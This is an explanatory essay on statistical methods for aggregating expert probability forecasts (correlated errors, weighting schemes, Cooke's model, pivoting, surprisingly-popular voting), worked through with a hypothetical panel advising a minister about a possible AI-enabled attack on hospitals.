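The correlation between experts' errors determines how much a larger panel helps. Suppose *n* equally good experts each have an error with variance *v*, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average is then (*v*/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Independent experts would achieve the same accuracy with a smaller panel of:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

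A panel of 40 experts with a correlation of *r* = 0.3 is equivalent to about 3 independent experts (40/12.7). Doubling the panel to 80 raises that number only from 3.1 to 3.2, and no panel with this correlation can exceed 1/*r*, or about 3.3. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Even with a correlation of 0.1, a thousand-member committee is equivalent to only about ten independent voters, according to *Odds Law* (2026).

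The formula assumes that every pair of experts has the same correlation. But two company experts probably share more errors than a company expert and an intelligence official do, so the benefit of adding an expert depends on where that person works.

Suppose a hypothetical panel has 24 company, 10 university and 6 government experts. Group errors have a variance of 1, and individual errors have a variance of 4. If every expert counts equally, the groups have weights of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. Group errors then contribute 0.6² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.445 to the variance of the average, and individual errors contribute 4/40 = 0.1, for a total of 0.545. Adding ten more company experts makes the average less accurate, raising its variance to 0.597, because the company group's error now has 68% of the weight instead of 60%.

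Organisers can't calculate *r* from the answers to the question they care about, because those answers don't show whether the experts share an error. They have to estimate it from other questions with known answers, or guess it from earlier panels. Trying several values of *r* is safer than treating 40 experts' answers as independent.

### One panel, opposite decisions

Suppose the experts within each group on this panel all give the same answer. The company experts say 1%, the university experts 3% and the government experts 9%. The minister should act if the probability is above 2.5%, because acting would cost one-fortieth of the harm it would prevent.

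| Method | Every expert counts equally | Every group counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Average the log-odds | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Average the probabilities | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| Take the median | 1% | 3% |

The three answers in the first row have log-odds of −4.60, −3.48 and −2.31. Weighting them by headcount gives −3.97, which converts back to a probability of 1.8%. Weighting the groups equally gives −3.46, or 3.0%.

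According to two of the six results, the minister should wait, and according to the other four, she should act. Anyone who chooses the method after seeing the experts' answers can therefore determine the decision. The organisers should choose one main method before the experts reply, and publish the other methods' results beside the main one.

Averaging log-odds makes sense if each group gives a noisy estimate of the same number, while averaging probabilities makes sense if one group is right and nobody knows which. In the second case, if the three groups are equally likely to be right, the probability of an attack is the plain average, 4.3%.

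*Forecasting* (2020), a review, reports that averaging probabilities is the more common practice and that the average becomes more underconfident as the crowd becomes more diverse. When an event is rare, a few high answers strongly affect the average. The six officials make up 15% of this panel but account for half of the 2.7% average.

Suppose the whole panel relied on outdated attack figures, making every answer one log-odds unit too low. Correcting the error would raise the 3.0% to 7.9% and the 1.8% to 4.9%. Reweighting the answers would not remove the error, because every answer contains it.

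Averages can also be too close to 50%, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains. If a coin is equally likely to have any bias, and two experts each see one flip come up heads, each should put the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. The right combined answer is also 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but it is 3/4 if they saw different flips, because together they have seen two heads. Forecasters therefore often "extremise" an average, which means multiplying its log-odds by a number greater than 1.

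This adjustment is dangerous for rare events because the result depends heavily on the starting point. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) used a multiplier of 2.5, which an earlier study of more than 2,000 forecasters had found to be about right for crowds that included experts. Applied to this panel's 3.0%, it gives 0.017%, because the adjustment starts from an even chance and 3.0% is far below that. If such attacks normally had a 1% chance, the experts' evidence would have raised the probability, and the same multiplier applied from 1% would give 15%. Organisers who can't defend a particular starting point should leave the average unadjusted.

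### When groups should not count equally

Giving each group equal weight prevents the largest profession from outvoting the others, but the result depends on how the organisers define the groups. If they split the company experts into developers of open and closed models, making four groups, the average log-odds gives 2.3%. If they split the officials into cyber defence and intelligence instead, it gives 4.0%. Both divisions are reasonable, but only one leads the minister to act, so the organisers should fix the groups and their weights before anyone answers.

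Equal weights are wrong when one group really does know something the others don't. Suppose the company experts have watched the newest model fail against every hospital system that had current patches. If that makes the variance of their group error a quarter of each other group's, the best weights are 4:1:1, and the combined answer falls to 1.7%. If the officials are better informed instead, because they have read a hostile service's plans, weights of 1:1:4 give 5.3%.

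Neither group should get the extra weight just by claiming it. If outsiders see the evidence in confidence and find it persuasive, they will change their own answers, so nobody has to decide how far to trust the insiders. If secrecy rules prevent this, the minister should see the result with and without the extra weight.

Equal weights can also make the average noisier, because six officials' individual errors then count as much as those of 24 company experts. With these group sizes, equal weights are more accurate than weighting by headcount only if the variance of group errors is more than about a twelfth of the variance of individual errors. LEAP found small gaps between professions, which imply a ratio of at most about a sixtieth, so weighting by headcount would have done slightly better for forecasts of AI progress. The gap between industry and government toxicologists was large enough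 to favour equal weights.

Several other methods try to improve on fixed weights. Each needs some extra information, which may not exist for a rare event.

| Method | Extra information | Error it targets | Use for rare events that may never be scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial pooling | Likely size of group errors | Group | Yes, but the size is an assumption |
| Cooke's performance weights | Answers to seed questions | Individual and group | As a check on overconfidence |
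| Palley and Soll's pivot | Guesses at the others' average | Overcounting of shared information | Unreliable near 0% |
| "Surprisingly popular" answer | Guesses at how others will vote | Mistakes by the majority | Possible for a yes-or-no question, but untested |

### Partial pooling of group effects

Partial pooling is a compromise between weighting every person equally and weighting every group equally. It gives each group a weight proportional to 1/(*G* + *I*/*n*), where *G* is the variance of group errors, *I* is the variance of individual errors and *n* is the number of people in the group. The weights are proportional to group size when *G* is zero and almost equal when *G* is very large.

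Suppose the members of each group now disagree among themselves, but their average log-odds stay the same. With the earlier variances of 1 and 4, company experts get 39% of the weight, university experts 33% and officials 28%. The combined probability is 2.7%, just above the minister's threshold.

The same calculation adjusts each group's own result. It lowers the officials' 9% to 5.6%, because an average of six people's answers could be high partly by chance. It raises the company experts' 1% only to 1.2%.

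Partial pooling assumes that group errors scatter around zero, so that before hearing the evidence nobody has reason to expect one group to be closer to the truth. If the officials do know something the other groups don't, the method treats part of that knowledge as noise. It also can't detect an error that shifts every group's answers together.

Partial pooling also needs a value for *G*, and three groups provide very little evidence about it, so organisers have to take a value from earlier surveys. If they assumed gaps as small as LEAP's, the combined probability would be 2.0% and the minister would wait. Statisticians can check partial pooling where results arrive later, as with exam scores or batting averages, but a panel on rare attacks may never have results to check against. The organisers can still use the method if they show the result for several values of *G*.

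### Cooke's performance weights

Roger Cooke's Classical Model gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert usually gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If the expert's probabilities are accurate, then over many questions about 5% of the true answers will fall below the lowest value, 45% between the lowest and middle values, 45% between the middle and highest values, and 5% above the highest.

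The method compares the share that falls in each of those four places, *s*, with the expected share, *p*. With *N* questions, it calculates 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*). The expert's accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least that bad by chance.

Suppose two experts each answer ten questions. For the first, five of the true answers fall in each of the two middle parts, and the expert scores 0.55. For the second, who is overconfident, three true answers fall below the range, three above it and two in each middle part. The second expert scores 0.002, about 1/300 of the first expert's score.

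The method multiplies this score by another that rewards narrow ranges, so experts can't do well by giving very wide ones. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight.

In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020), Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi tested the method on 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. They calculated weights from about 80% of each study's questions and scored the results on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. About three-quarters of the experts were so badly calibrated that a standard statistical test would have rejected their claimed accuracy.

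Averaging experts' full distributions is better than averaging the endpoints of their ranges. If one expert gives a range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints produces a range of 5 to 6, which neither believes, while averaging the distributions keeps both possibilities. In the same 49 studies, averaging experts' middle estimates produced errors 1.46 times as large as taking the middle of the averaged distribution.

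Cooke devised the method and helped write this evaluation, so outside criticism matters. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that an early comparison, in which the method beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases, used Cooke's own measure and tested the weights on the same questions used to set them. Later tests used separate questions but mostly kept his measure. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes conflicting results from early tests by others. In one, performance weights won in nine of 14 studies, which could have been chance. The paper also cites a very large analysis that used a plainer measure, closeness to the true value, in which performance weights won 74% of the time.

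The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions. Seven of the experts could each get anywhere from none of the weight to all of it, depending on which 13 of those questions were counted. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their tests support the method in general, not any particular set of weights.

Seed questions may also contain less information than their number suggests. The accuracy score is calculated as if they were independent, but Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, estimates that the 18 to 21 questions in each of three social-science studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In the worst of Calleo's simulations, the statistical test behind the score rejected 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. The same problem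 would arise if organisers asked about flaws in ten software products in the month that a powerful new model came out, because an expert who underestimated the model would get all ten wrong for that one reason.

Seed questions are least helpful for rare events. Organisers can ask how many serious flaws a company will report next quarter, but skill at answering that may not carry over to forecasting an unprecedented attack. They could use other rare events as seeds, but would need many. If 20 independent events all fail to happen, the result favours a forecaster who gave each a 1% chance over one who gave each 3% by only 1.5 to 1.

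A dozen or so seed questions can still show which experts' ranges are too narrow and whether the whole panel leans in one direction. Few other methods can detect such a shared error. But a correction based on seed questions may not carry over to the question that matters. When Fortuna and Bertalanič used known answers to recalibrate language models, they removed the models' overall bias but not their shared errors on particular questions.

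### Correcting for information that everyone has

A simple average of experts' answers gives too much weight to information they share. If 40 experts have read the same public report and ten of them also have evidence of their own, the report influences all 40 answers, while each piece of private evidence influences only one.

Palley and Soll, in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, proposed asking each expert for two numbers, their own estimate and their guess at the average of everyone else's. Experts with private evidence know that others lack it, so they expect the average to be closer to the public report than their own answer is. The gap between the actual and predicted averages therefore points away from the shared information. The simplest version of the correction, called the minimal pivot, moves the average that much further:

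corrected average = actual average + (actual average − predicted average)

If this panel's average probability is 2.7% and its members expected an average of 2.0%, adding the 0.7-point difference to the panel's average gives a corrected figure of 3.4%. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) argues for doubling the correction, which would give 4.1%.

Rilling tested both versions on 12 datasets about calories, grocery prices, biased coins, basketball games and general knowledge. For calories, the typical error was 419 with a simple average, 399 with the minimal pivot and 382 with the doubled pivot. The doubled pivot beat the simple average in all 12 datasets, though in two of them the difference could have been due to chance.

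The mathematics assumes that each well-informed person has a different private clue and that everyone can guess sensibly what others think. Company experts who have all seen the same internal test violate the first assumption. In a coin experiment where the insiders had all seen the same flips, Rilling's correction reduced the error only from 9.3 points to 8.5. When the insiders had seen different flips, it reduced the error from 12.8 points to 9.4.

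The pivot needs no scored questions, so organisers could use it for an event that never happens. But it can give impossible answers when probabilities are small. If the experts had expected an average of 6%, the minimal pivot would give −0.6%. Palley and Soll also found that the method worked less well when the true probability was close to 0 or 1. For rare attacks, organisers would do better to treat a large gap between the actual and predicted averages as a reason to ask the experts what they think others don't know.

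Martinie and colleagues instead use the same two answers to give experts more weight the further their estimate is from what they expect others to say. An extremised version of their method beat both a simple average and the pivot on 500 true-or-false science statements. But the method would also give a lot of weight to someone with a badly mistaken view who knows that nobody shares it, which makes it risky for a small panel.

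### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, apply a related idea to questions with a fixed set of answers. Their method picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. For example, they asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. A minority knew that the capital is Harrisburg and that most people would get it wrong. "No" therefore received more votes than predicted, and it was the right answer.

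In theory, the method finds the best answer the available evidence supports, if people reason well and know roughly how the vote would split under each possible answer. Across 490 questions about state capitals, trivia, skin lesions and art prices, it made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals and 14% for trivia.

Predicting the future is harder, because nobody in the crowd knows the answer. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) tested the method on American football games, elections and basketball games. Among people who had done well on a knowledge test, it got 130 of 216 football games right, against 127.5 for a majority vote (a tie counted as half). For elections, it got 91 of 110 right, against 87.5. Among people who merely rated themselves extremely knowledgeable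 about politics, it did worse than a majority vote. A published statistical forecast beat it in all three studies.

The method returns an answer rather than a probability. All 40 experts would say no if asked whether a major attack will happen next year. A better question is, "Given current evidence, is the probability above 2.5%?" The 16 university and government experts would say yes, giving that answer 40% of the votes.

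The outcome then depends on how the company experts expect the others to vote. If they predict 10% yes votes and the rest of the panel predicts 50%, the average prediction is 26%, so "yes" is surprisingly popular and wins. If the company experts had met a few officials and predicted 50% as well, "no" would win, even though nobody's opinion of the danger had changed. On a panel of strangers from different professions, the method may measure how well the members know one another.

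It is also open to manipulation, since an expert who wants "yes" to win can predict a low share of yes votes. Prelec and colleagues suggest using a scoring rule that rewards accurate predictions and honest answers without needing a known outcome. They note that the method can handle questions nobody can ever verify. It could therefore be used for rare events, but the tests all used questions with known answers, so there is no evidence of how well it works without them.

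### What to give the minister

A single figure would hide most of what this panel learned. The organisers should start with each group's answer and its main reason, and say who could check that reason. (The reasons here are invented.)

| Group | Answer | Main reason | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company (24) | 1% | The newest model failed against patched hospital systems | Outsiders who sign a confidentiality agreement |
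| University (10) | 3% | Recorded attacks on hospitals have grown slowly | Anyone |
| Government (6) | 9% | A hostile service is mapping hospital networks | People with security clearances |

The organisers can then summarise the combined result in a short statement: "The method we chose in advance gives 3.0%. Other reasonable methods give between 1% and 4.3%. The threshold for action is 2.5%, so the decision depends on the method." If every result had fallen on the same side of the threshold, they could say so in one sentence and move the calculations to an appendix.

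The spread across methods doesn't include error that all the experts share, so the organisers should also report how large that error would have to be to change the decision. Here, a shared error of only 0.2 log-odds units would account for the difference between 3.0% and 2.5%. If the whole panel could be off by a full unit in either direction, the plausible range around 3.0% runs from 1.1% to 7.9%. The organisers should name the most likely source of such an error, such as attack figures that predate the newest models.

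When the decision is this close, checking the reasons behind the answers will probably help more than averaging them another way. Before everyone answers again, a few company experts with clearances could read the intelligence about hospital networks, and a few officials could read the test results. Every method in the earlier table would favour waiting if the officials lowered their estimates to 1%, or acting if the company experts raised theirs to 9%.
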